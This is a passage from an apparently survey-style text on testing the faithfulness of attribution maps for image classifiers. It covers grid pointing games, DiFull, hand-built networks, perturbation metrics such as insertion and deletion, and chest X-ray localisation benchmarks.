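Yang and Kim's first measure is the object's average score in the object network minus its average score in the scene network. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the attribution methods, and Gradient did poorly. The second measure uses only the scene network and counts how often the pasted object scores lower than the patch of scene it covers. Grad-CAM and Gradient did best on this measure. For the third, Yang and Kim added a dog to a scene and adjusted the dog's pixels until the network's outputs were almost the same as without it. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and Gradient still scored the dog's area much higher than they had without the dog in over 80% of the images.

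Another experiment varied how informative a dog was about the scene. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog cut the accuracy on that scene from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing the dog cut the accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's importance. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed, and the dog's outline remained visible in all of them.

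These results agree with the randomisation tests, which Gradient and Grad-CAM pass and Guided Backpropagation fails. But Gradient's good result on the third measure may be partly due to noise. A map of random scores has nearly the same average over any large area, so adding a dog would not change that average. Equal outputs also don't prove that the network ignored the dog, since the adjustment may have found pixels whose effects cancel.

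In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues used the background as the planted feature. Their bird-versus-dog network classified 97% of pictures correctly from the background alone. They treated the background as the ground truth, and the maps from 15 methods had SSIM scores between 0.78 and 0.98 against a lenient version of its mask. This version weights the background by each method's own map of the empty background, so an edge detector would probably score well too.

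They also asked 54 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a company should sell various classifiers. For the one that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 with Gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients maps. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) dispute this ground truth. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate when given only the background or only the animal. High accuracy on backgrounds shows that a network can use the background, but the network may also use the animal.

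To remedy this, they took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced each label with 0 or 1 by coin toss, so that the bird carried no information about the label. They then altered part of each image labeled 1, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. A network that gets well over half of the test images right must therefore be using the alteration. The target region includes every place where an alteration could appear, even in unaltered images, because a network can also use the absence of one.

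Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. A faithful map should put nearly all its attribution mass on the target region, but none of the five methods they tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, while a random map would have scored 40%. Maps often marked a watermark when it was present but missed its area when the network relied on its absence.

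They also tried keeping the true label with probability $r$, so that the bird was partly informative. The Shapley formula then sets a minimum for the alteration's share of the credit. For a perfect network, the alteration raises accuracy by 0.5 if it comes first and by at least $1-r$ if it comes after the bird. The average of the two, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,(0.5+1-r)}{0.5}=1.5-r$$

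At $r=0.8$, the alteration should get at least 70% of the credit. As $r$ rose, SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as expected, but its scores for other alterations did not, even though SHAP approximates Shapley values. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a real network, developers train another that must use a known feature and check whether the map highlights it.

### The grid pointing game

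Tiling whole photographs creates an image with several objects without any cutting and pasting. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) introduced the grid pointing game in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*. They combine photographs of different classes in a grid and compute a map for one class at a time. The result is the attribution mass in the cell $G$ that shows this class, with negative scores set to zero:

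$$L=\frac{\sum_{p\in G}\max(0,R_p)}{\sum_{p}\max(0,R_p)}$$

In a two-by-two grid, an even map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1.

The experimenters use only photographs that the network classifies individually with at least 0.99 confidence. They assume such a photograph contains strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. But confidence depends on the differences between class scores, so a photograph can contain considerable evidence for a second class and still meet this threshold.

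Suppose a network gives a photograph of one dog breed a score of 20 for that breed, 12 for a similar breed and very low scores for everything else. Its confidence in the first breed is above 0.999. Suppose this photograph is then in a grid with a photograph of the second breed, which scores 20 for that breed, and two photographs that score 0 for it. If the network averages the scores of the four cells, the grid scores 8 for the second breed, and 12/32 of that comes from the first dog. A perfectly faithful map would get $L=0.625$, and a method that ignored the first dog would score higher despite being less faithful.

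In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele show a grid with two dog breeds in opposite corners. Covering one dog changes the network's score for the other's breed, so the network seems to use both dogs when it scores that breed. The paper finds that in many apparent failures in the grid pointing game, the attribution method highlights features that the network might use.

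### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues remove the assumption by changing the network. In their test, DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores. The score for the top-left cell's class cannot depend on any pixel outside that cell, so any attribution elsewhere is wrong.

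DiFull also repeats a class. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, but only one of them is connected to the score that the map explains:

```
Photographs                 Effect on the top-left score

goldfinch | bus             possible   | impossible
----------+----------       -----------+-----------
teapot    | goldfinch       impossible | impossible
```

A method that highlights everything resembling a goldfinch will mark both birds, even though the score depends on only one.

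DiFull networks are artificial, so Rao and colleagues add a less drastic version called DiPart. The convolutional layers process the whole grid as usual, but each head receives only the features centred over its own cell. Pixels just outside a cell can still affect its score because the filters overlap the border. The two versions gave similar results.

Neither version tests whether a map marks the right part of the connected photograph. Rao and colleagues therefore call DiFull a coarse sanity check that every faithful method should pass, though passing does not prove a method faithful. Unlike the randomisation tests, DiFull checks where the scores are.

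### Results at different depths

The methods normally explain different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM explains only what comes after the last convolutional layer, while Gradient explains the whole network. To compare them fairly, Rao and colleagues applied every method at the image, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. They treated everything below the chosen layer as fixed preprocessing and stretched the resulting map to the size of the grid.

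The first study used VGG11 and ResNet18 and produced 2,000 maps per method for each test. The extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), added LRP and five more networks: VGG19, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. The table summarises both.

| Method | Grid pointing game, from the image | Grid pointing game, from the last layer | DiFull |
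|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation | close to an even map | little or no better | nearly perfect |
| Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients | close to an even map | about as good as Grad-CAM | nearly perfect |
| LRP, positive contributions only in the convolutional layers | good | good | nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | below an even map | good | marks both photographs of the class |
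| Occlusion | good for about half of the maps | much better | good, slightly worse at later layers |
| RISE | poor | somewhat better | poor for about half of the maps |

In the grid pointing game, much of Grad-CAM's advantage over Integrated Gradients comes from the layer at which people usually apply it. The two methods perform about equally well when both start from the last layer. Users have to choose between a detailed map that often looks like noise and a coarse last-layer map that leaves most of the network unexplained.

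Gradient gains so little at the last layer because most of these networks average the features over all positions right after it. Every position then has the same gradient, so the map scores exactly 0.25.

Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests but marks a photograph that cannot affect the output. Guided Backpropagation fails those tests but is nearly perfect on DiFull. This is not strong evidence in its favour, because any method that passes a signal back along the network's connections will do well on DiFull. No connection leads to the other cells, so the signal cannot reach them, even if all the remaining weights are random. A good DiFull result therefore doesn't show that a method can identify the right object when two objects are both connected to the output, as they are in an ordinary photograph.

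RISE does poorly because of its random masks. If a mask leaves part of the connected cell and part of another cell visible, both parts get the same credit for the output. With 1,000 masks, these accidental pairings did not average out.

All the networks in these studies are convolutional, and Rao and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work. DiFull would work for a transformer if each photograph passed through it separately. DiPart would not restrict a transformer much, because attention between patches lets the features over one cell contain information from the whole grid. The convolutional results may not carry over to transformers, since Hesse and colleagues found that Grad-CAM could separate two bird species on VGG16 but not on ViT-B/16.

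### Why Grad-CAM marks a disconnected photograph

Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull follows from its formula. Take a network that averages its last feature maps over the connected cell $G$, which has $n$ positions, and then applies one weight $w_k$ to each feature map:

$$f_c=\frac1n\sum_{(u,v)\in G}\sum_k w_kA^k_{uv}$$

The gradient with respect to $A^k_{uv}$ is $w_k/n$ inside $G$ and zero outside it, so the gradients themselves show which cell is connected. But Grad-CAM averages them over all $hw$ positions in the grid before using them, which gives

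$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{hw}\cdot n\cdot\frac{w_k}{n}=\frac{w_k}{hw},\qquad H_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{hw}\sum_k w_kA^k_{uv}\Big)$$

The region $G$ has disappeared from the formula. Every position gets the score that its features would earn if it were connected.

This example uses invented numbers, with one position per cell and two feature maps. The first responds to feathers and has a weight of 1, and the second responds to metal and has a weight of −1.

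```
                          Goldfinch    Bus    Teapot    Goldfinch
Connected to the score?      yes       no       no         no
Feathers                      4         0        1          5
Metal                         1         3        3          1
Grad-CAM                    0.75        0        0        1.00
Gradient × feature            3         0        0          0
```

The disconnected goldfinch gets the highest Grad-CAM score because its feathers activate the first feature map more strongly. Only 43% of the attribution mass falls on the connected goldfinch. The method in the last row multiplies each feature by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps, and it puts all of its mass in the connected goldfinch's cell.

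Draelos and Carin make this argument against Grad-CAM in their work on HiResCAM, which uses the position-by-position product. HiResCAM differs from Gradient×Input at the last layer only in how it handles negative values, and Gradient×Input at that layer was nearly perfect on DiFull.

The DiFull maps fit the derivation well. When Rao and colleagues averaged many Grad-CAM maps, the scores concentrated in the two corners with the repeated class. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, did not have this problem. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also had it, although they estimate a feature map's weight from its effect on the class score, not from averaged gradients. The problem therefore comes from giving each feature map a single weight for the whole image, however a method calculates it.

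In an ordinary network that averages over the whole grid, the gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing. This is why Grad-CAM can do well in the grid pointing game and badly on DiFull. Averaging loses information when a feature's effect depends on its position. Suppose a network detects whether a red object is on the left by subtracting the "red" feature on the right from the one on the left. The two gradients are 1 and −1, their average is 0, and the Grad-CAM map is blank. The network that answered questions in CLEVR-XAI also treats positions differently, and Arras and colleagues suspected that averaging was a problem there too.

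### How LRP keeps its scores in the right cell

LRP was the only method that did well in the grid pointing game at all depths, but this depended on its settings. Rao and colleagues varied $\gamma$, a parameter that gives extra weight to positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives the epsilon rule, and as $\gamma$ grows without limit, only positive contributions count. Maps of the image located the right cell poorly with values up to 0.01 and well with the larger values they tried, 0.1 and above.

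They explain this by the signs of the scores. If only positive contributions are passed backwards, a region with a positive score at the last convolutional layer keeps a positive score down to the pixels. The epsilon rule already finds the right cell at the last layer, so the pixel-level map mostly highlights the same cell. This map looks more detailed than a last-layer map, but it leaves out the negative contributions from the layers between the last convolutional layer and the pixels.

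Sixt and colleagues had objected that with these settings, later layers can only strengthen or weaken whole areas of an LRP map. The grid results suggest that this is enough to tell apart photographs that each fill a quarter of the image. The grids don't test objects that touch or overlap, which are harder to tell apart.

LRP's good DiFull result also depends on how the network is written. Rao and colleagues inserted a layer with two extra neurons that add up all the activity in the disconnected cells, one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. The two cancel in the next layer, so the modified network gives the same output as the original for every image. But LRP that counts only positive contributions ignores the negative neuron. If the connected cell contributes 2 and the extra neurons contribute 100 and −100, the output is still 2, but 100/102 of the relevance goes to photographs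 that have no effect on the output. In their example maps, nearly all the relevance moved to the disconnected cells.

### Smoothing the maps

Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input find the wrong cell almost as often as the right one when they start from the pixels. Rao and colleagues improved both by blurring the finished map. The score counts only positive values, so a noisy map with many positive and negative values can hide a real difference between two cells:

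```
                     Right cell        Wrong cell      Mass in right cell
Original scores    5  -4   5  -4     4  -5   4  -5            0.56
Averaged               0.5               -0.5                 1.00
```

The right cell has 10 of the 18 positive points in the original map. Averaging shows that its scores add up to a positive number and the wrong cell's scores to a negative one. Kapishnikov and colleagues similarly add up Integrated Gradients scores over regions.

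On the VGG networks, blurred Integrated Gradients maps computed at the input pixels did better in the grid pointing game than Grad-CAM maps computed at the last layer, even though the Integrated Gradients maps explain the whole network. Blurring also made the two methods more likely to do well on the same grids. On VGG19, the rank correlation between their results rose from 0.30 to 0.78 with a 129-pixel blur, and on ResNet152 it rose from 0.16 to 0.48. DiFull scores fell slightly because the blur spread some of the attribution across the borders between images.

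On ResNet18 and ResNet152, blurring helped Integrated Gradients but not Gradient×Input. Rao and colleagues suspected the cause was batch normalisation, which recentres the values between layers and so changes which contributions are positive. When they tested VGG networks with batch normalisation, blurring no longer helped Gradient×Input.

The blur that beat Grad-CAM was 257 pixels wide, while a cell is 224 pixels wide. A blur that wide suits a test with four large photographs, but it would merge the scores of small objects next to each other.

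### Mosaics and negative scores

Arias-Duart and colleagues (2022) introduced a similar test in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*. Their mosaics contain two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs, so a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.5. Like the grid pointing game, the test assumes that the evidence for a class lies mainly in photographs of that class. Because both target photographs count as correct, the score cannot detect the fault that DiFull revealed in Grad-CAM.

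Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extend the score to negative attributions, which should fall on the other classes. Suppose a map has 60 positive and 10 negative points on the target photographs, and 20 positive and 5 negative points on the others. Three of their measures then give:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (the Focus score) | positive points on the target with all positive points | 60/80 = 0.75 |
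| Sensitivity | positive points on the target with all points on the target | 60/70 = 0.86 |
| Specificity | negative points on the others with all points on the others | 5/25 = 0.20 |

The map does well on the first two measures, but most of its points on the irrelevant photographs are positive, so it wrongly marks those photographs as evidence for the class.

Fresz and colleagues found that B-cos networks, which produce their own attribution maps, had high precision but specificity close to zero, because the maps contain hardly any negative values. On 10,000 mosaics of ImageNet photographs, no method did well on every measure. With ResNet-50, the highest average specificity was below 0.6. Integrated Gradients stayed near 0.5 on most measures. LIME, which hides groups of pixels and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses, had the highest average precision on ResNet-50. On VGG11,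 Grad-CAM ranked first and LIME fifth.

They also used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent the rankings are across mosaics. Alpha is 1 if the methods rank in the same order for every mosaic and about 0 if the rankings are random.

| Mosaics | Alpha for precision, ResNet-50 | Alpha for precision, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
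| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The mountain dogs had low precision as well as inconsistent rankings. Fresz and colleagues chose these breeds because they look alike, so a photograph of one probably contains evidence for the other, as in the grid with two dogs. The low precision may therefore reflect the evidence the network used. Low network accuracy can also reduce precision, because a faithful map should not cleanly separate photographs that the network confuses. VGG11 gave the target class the highest score in only 35% of the ImageNet mosaics, compared with 63% for ResNet-50.

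For cats and sports cars, which networks can easily tell apart, the difficult mosaics mostly differed from one method to another. The highest rank correlation between two methods' precision scores was below 0.6, and most were close to zero. When one method misses the right photograph, another may still find it, so the failure often comes from the method rather than the image.

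## Networks with hand-set weights and the check on perturbation scores

Attribution methods often have to run the network on altered versions of the image they are explaining. Occlusion covers patches of the image, and Integrated Gradients fades the objects in gradually. A network that labels every normal image correctly may treat these altered versions quite differently. Kim and colleagues' networks, for example, had high accuracy in every bucket, but their training images included no half-bright boxes, so nobody knows what rule the networks apply to one.

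High accuracy may not even show which objects a network uses in normal images. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and one at the edge. The network labelled both images correctly, and it was still always right when shown only the edge objects, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the central ones. Testing each combination of objects, as Kim and colleagues did, would have revealed this shortcut. But such a test only includes or removes whole objects, so it doesn't show how the network handles faded or partly covered ones.

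In DiFull, Rao and colleagues wire the network so that certain pixels cannot affect the output, but this does not guarantee that the other pixels do. Zhang and colleagues therefore set their network's weights by hand, so that they know which pixels affect the output and which do not.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

In the main task, the network outputs the most common colour in an image, excluding the background. Each image has four patches on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). The patches are triangles, squares or circles of random size, each with its own colour. Each pixel in a patch takes either the patch's colour or the background's, with equal probability.

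The first layers detect colours, one pixel at a time. They use ReLU units to check whether a whole number $x$ equals a chosen number $N$:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),\qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

The first function is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only if $x=N$. A detector for the colour $(R,G,B)$ combines three such checks:

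$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

For the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel with exactly that value passes all three checks and gives 1, while a pixel with the value (255, 127, 1) passes only two and gives 0.

Convolutional layers then add up the detections for each colour. Fully connected layers pass the counts on unchanged and are included only to make the network resemble an ordinary classifier. A final softmax step turns the counts into probabilities, so a higher count for one colour lowers the probabilities of the others.

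Pixels of the winning colour raise its probability and form the positive mask. Pixels of the other three colours lower it and form the negative mask. The overall mask combines the two and excludes the background. Zhang and colleagues give every relevant pixel the same weight, 1 or −1, which matches each pixel's effect on the colour counts but not on the probabilities. If the counts are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the winning colour's probability is 0.83. One more pixel of the second colour lowers it to 0.70, but one more of the fourth lowers it only to 0.81. An attribution map that reflected this difference would score lower.

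Zhang and colleagues also imitate the Unseen Data Effect, their name for the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. They add channels that switch on for any colour the network wasn't designed to handle and feed into the counting layers through random connections. A black pixel can therefore disturb the counts, even though it looks almost the same as the background.

### How the methods score

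Let $a_j$ be a map's score for pixel $j$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let $g_j$ be the mask's value there. Zhang and colleagues calculate

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_j|a_jg_j|}{\sum_j|a_j|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\sum_j|a_jg_j|}{\sum_j|g_j|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls on the mask. Recall is high only if the map covers all the relevant pixels at close to full strength. Suppose four relevant pixels score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and two background pixels score 0.5 each. The relevant pixels have 2 of the 3 units of attribution, so precision is 2/3. They would have 4 units at full strength, so recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.57. Only positive scores count for the positive mask, and only negative scores count for the negative mask. A method fails if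 its F1 is below 0.5.

| Method | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | passes on the overall mask, fails on the positive and negative masks | finds the coloured pixels but often gives them the wrong sign |
| LIME | passes or fails | how the software divides the image into regions |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | fail with a black baseline, pass with the background colour | the baseline |
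| Grad-CAM | passes on a smoothed positive mask | high recall, but blur lowers precision |
| Extremal perturbations, Fong and colleagues' mask search | passes on a smoothed positive mask | high recall, low precision |
| Information bottleneck attribution, which restricts the information passing through a hidden layer | passes on a smoothed positive mask | high precision and recall |

Every patch in these images affects the output, so the overall mask doesn't test whether a method can distinguish between objects. A map that marked every pixel that differs from the background would get a perfect score without using any information from the network. Only the signs of the attributions show whether a method can distinguish between objects, and DeepSHAP often gets the signs wrong.

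Even the positive mask is a lenient test, so a failure is more informative than a pass. If the winning colour has 40% of the coloured pixels, a map that highlights all the coloured pixels equally has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1, and it passes with an F1 of 0.57.

Part of Integrated Gradients' improvement with the right baseline is automatic, because background pixels that equal the baseline always score zero. With a black baseline, these pixels can get nonzero scores, but the scores aren't simply mistakes, because turning a grey pixel black can change this network's output. The masks assume that removing a pixel means replacing it with the background colour, so testing the effect of turning pixels black requires different masks for the same network.

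Zhang and colleagues did not test the plain Gradient method in this setting. They ranked eight methods by F1 on the positive mask. Guided Backpropagation came third and Grad-CAM last, although Grad-CAM did better than Guided Backpropagation in the randomisation tests. Grad-CAM's blur probably explains much of this reversal, since half the pixels in each patch are background.

### Insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N

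Photographs don't come with masks of this kind, so researchers often judge a map by changing pixels and watching the output. In the deletion test, they replace pixels with a fill value such as black or grey, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and plot the probability of the class. A good map should make the probability fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map should give a large area. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) classifies both as tests of faithfulness.

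Sensitivity-N ignores the order. It repeatedly picks a random set $S$ of $N$ pixels and calculates the correlation between their total attribution and the drop in the output when they are replaced:

$$\mathrm{corr}_{S:\,|S|=N}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}R_i,\ f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

The experimenter then repeats this for different values of $N$.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether these tests, with black as the fill value, ranked the eight methods in the same order as F1 on the positive mask. They report rank correlations of 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N, but the standard formula applied to the ranks in their table gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02. If the ranks are right, none of the three tests was a useful substitute for the masks here, though the comparison covers only eight methods in one setting.

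They attribute this to the Unseen Data Effect, because black is not one of the colours in the design. For a second version of the network, which they say is free of the effect, they report higher correlations of 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. But that comparison uses the overall mask instead of the positive one, and they write in the appendix that the second network still responds to unseen colours. The deletion test also ranks the eight methods identically in both cases, so its agreement with the masks can only have changed because the F1 ranking did. In that ranking, occlusion moved from sixth to second and information bottleneck attribution from second to last.

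In another task, the network counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after division by 30. There the three tests have correlations with F1 of 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. Removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues altered the tests to count the steps at which a single pixel changes the answer. That count equals the number of white pixels removed, so close agreement with F1 was nearly guaranteed. The eleven entries also include a random map, a constant map and Integrated Gradients twice.

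The worry is still reasonable, since a network's output can fall because an altered image is unlike the images it was trained on, rather than because the missing pixels mattered. This may affect insertion more than deletion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first few steps largely determine both scores, and that in insertion the images at those steps are still nearly blank.

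### Disagreement without unfamiliar inputs

Insertion and deletion can also contradict each other when the rule is known exactly and no input is unfamiliar. In the baseball example, the network uses the glove if a hitter is present and the bat otherwise. The table compares two maps of a scene with a hitter, a glove and a bat, and lists the output before the first step and after each one.

| Order of importance in the map | Deletion | Insertion |
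|---|---|---|
| glove, bat, hitter | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| bat, glove, hitter | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

The first map scores better on deletion because the output falls as soon as the glove is removed. The second scores better on insertion because the bat alone is enough to raise the output, although the network did not use it in the full scene.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible for three common criteria. The first measures whether the selected features alone preserve the output, the second how far the output falls without them, and the third how accurately the scores predict changes in the output. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so disagreement between criteria isn't always a measurement error, and users have to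 justify a criterion by what they need the explanation for.

The scores used to compare attribution methods can also be inconsistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained one network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, Gradient×Input scored best if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and DeepSHAP scored best if they used random colours. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, which should leave the output almost unchanged, the ranking was roughly reversed. The edge detector was then among the best, although it uses no information about the network, because it gives low scores to large, uniform areas, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information that the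 network needs.

Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, as Fresz and colleagues did for mosaics. It never exceeded 0.48, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, the highest value was 0.37. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one network can show only that such scores may be unreliable, not that they always are.

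Guided Backpropagation beat the gradient methods in Binder and colleagues' occlusion comparison. That comparison is also a deletion test, so its ranking might change with a different fill or deletion order.

Later studies mostly confirm these doubts. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) applied these scores to a decision tree, whose exact explanation can be read from its branches. Even the best score was 30% away from the value a perfect explanation should get. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), a random mask on ImageNet photographs got a deletion score of 0.13, hardly worse than 0.10 for Gradient×Input and 0.08 for SmoothGrad. The insertion score separated the methods from the random mask more clearly.

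*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* tested several perturbation scores against the known shapes in its crowded synthetic images, and against FunnyBirds. Average Drop, which keeps the highlighted regions and suppresses the rest, agreed least with the ground truth. It could also give a good score to an almost uniform map, with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels. ROAD did much better. It compares the effects of removing the most and the least important pixels, and blends the gaps into their surroundings instead of leaving them black. However, the study treats 99% accuracy as a sign that the networks use the shapes, the kind of inference that Zhang and colleagues dispute.

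Researchers still use insertion and deletion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises maps for the difference between the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, and checks how the results vary with the fill. Akter and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat these scores only as complementary evidence because they depend on the fill, the regions and the order of removal.

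### Whether hand-built networks resemble trained ones

One objection to AttributionLab is that its hand-set networks are unlike any trained network. Its detectors respond to one exact colour but not to a shade that differs by a single unit, whereas a trained network would usually respond to both in the same way. A method might fail because of this sensitivity and still work well on ordinary classifiers.

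Zhang and colleagues reply that attribution methods are claimed to work for a whole class of networks, such as convolutional classifiers, so a failure on one network in the class refutes the claim, though a pass doesn't show that the method works on the others. They also point out that one of their networks has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, comparable to a small ResNet. Example maps from VGG16, trained on ImageNet, showed some of the same behaviour, including DeepSHAP's mixture of positive and negative scores on neighbouring pixels of similar colour. They concede that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones and that they did not study transformers.

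The reply is a good argument against the claim that a method is faithful on every network, but most users want to know whether it works on their own. Size doesn't answer that question, and with photographs nobody knows which signs are correct. Tomsett and colleagues had also tried simple models with known ground truth, but abandoned them because the results did not match those from more complex networks. AttributionLab is therefore more useful for exposing specific faults, such as a wrong baseline, than for predicting which method will do best on a trained classifier.

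*Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev, 2023) also uses a convolutional network built by hand, with rules closer to the problem of several objects. Each image is a three-by-three grid of small patterns, and the class depends on which patterns appear where. For example, a rule may require certain patterns in both of two positions, or in exactly one. On pixels that raised the class score, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad both had a precision of 0.70, with recalls of 0.76 and 0.77 respectively. On pixels that lowered it, their precision fell to 0.44 and 0.47. The two methods scored similarly even though only SmoothGrad passes the randomisation tests.

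Even here, the weights alone don't determine the correct map. Brandt and colleagues give full credit to every input of an "and" and divide the credit for an "or" among the inputs that are present. For the rule "$c$, and at least one of $a$ and $b$", with all three present, their ground truth for $c$, $a$ and $b$ is in the ratio 2:1:1. The Shapley formula gives 4:1:1, so a method that computed Shapley values exactly would still lose points.

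## Photographs and medical scans with regions marked by people

Benchmarks on photographs and medical scans use realistic networks, while hand-built networks may behave unlike the classifiers that people use. However, the correct answer is known for a hand-built network, whereas these benchmarks have only an expected region, which a person marks with a box or outline. The network may rely on context outside that region.

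In chest X-rays, a network can infer a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) from the chest tube used to treat it. Much of the tube may lie outside the area that a radiologist outlines, so an attribution map that correctly highlights the tube may not match the outline. For this reason, some studies also alter the image to test whether the network depends on the highlighted pixels.

### Both tests on the same chest X-rays

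Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran a randomisation test and a localisation test on the same eight methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; final version in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They used two public collections of chest X-rays, one with 10,675 images and outlines of pneumothorax, the other with 14,863 images and boxes around signs of pneumonia. For each collection, they trained an Inception v3 network to classify whether the disease was present, without using the outlines or boxes.

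The measure of localisation was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which treats the map as a ranking of pixels and scores how well the top of the ranking matches the marked region. If the region has two pixels, ranked first and third, precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, and the area is roughly their average, 0.83. A random map scores about the fraction of the image that the region covers.

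Arun and colleagues also scored a map made by averaging all the marked regions in the training and validation images. It shows where the disease usually appears and uses neither the network nor the X-ray being explained. This map scored 0.142 on pneumothorax and 0.465 on pneumonia. Among the attribution methods, only XRAI, Kapishnikov and colleagues' method of adding up Integrated Gradients scores over regions, did significantly better, with 0.224 and 0.519. The worst, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, scored 0.024 and 0.160. Networks trained on the marked regions reached 0.404 and 0.596.

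The randomisation test replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random values, from the top layer down, and measured the similarity between maps with SSIM. A method passed if its maps of the same X-ray from the trained and fully random networks were less similar than its maps of two different X-rays from the trained network. Each pair of results in the table gives pneumothorax first and pneumonia second.

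| Method | Passes randomisation | Beats the average region | Localises better with trained than random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no, yes | no, no | yes, yes |
| SmoothGrad | no, yes | no, no | no, no |
| Integrated Gradients | no, no | no, no | yes, no |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | no, yes | no, no | no, no |
| Grad-CAM | yes, yes | no, no | yes, yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | yes, yes | no, no | yes, no |
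| Guided Grad-CAM | yes, yes | no, no | yes, yes |
| XRAI | no, no | yes, yes | yes, yes |

Across the two collections, only one method beat the average region, and it failed the randomisation test both times.

The last column helps to explain this. On pneumonia, Guided Backpropagation passed the randomisation test, but its maps of the random network overlapped the boxes about as well as its maps of the trained network. SmoothGrad also passed, but its maps of the random network overlapped the boxes significantly better than its maps of the trained network. Training therefore changed both methods' maps without making them better at locating the disease. XRAI failed because its maps of the two networks were too similar, yet training improved their localisation. XRAI divides the X-ray into regions before scoring them, and the borders of those regions may keep SSIM high even when the scores change.

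Arun and colleagues judged each method only after randomising every layer, so the bug that Sixt and colleagues found in the original code makes Guided Backpropagation's pass less surprising. The pass mark depends on how similar the maps of two different patients are. Noisy maps have little in common, so a noisy method's maps must change a great deal to pass, which may be why Gradient failed on pneumothorax.

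Arun and colleagues also required two separately trained networks of the same design to produce similar maps. XRAI did best, with an SSIM of 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. A method that ignored the network would meet this requirement perfectly but fail the randomisation test. Two equally accurate networks may also rely on different parts of an X-ray, in which case faithful maps should differ.

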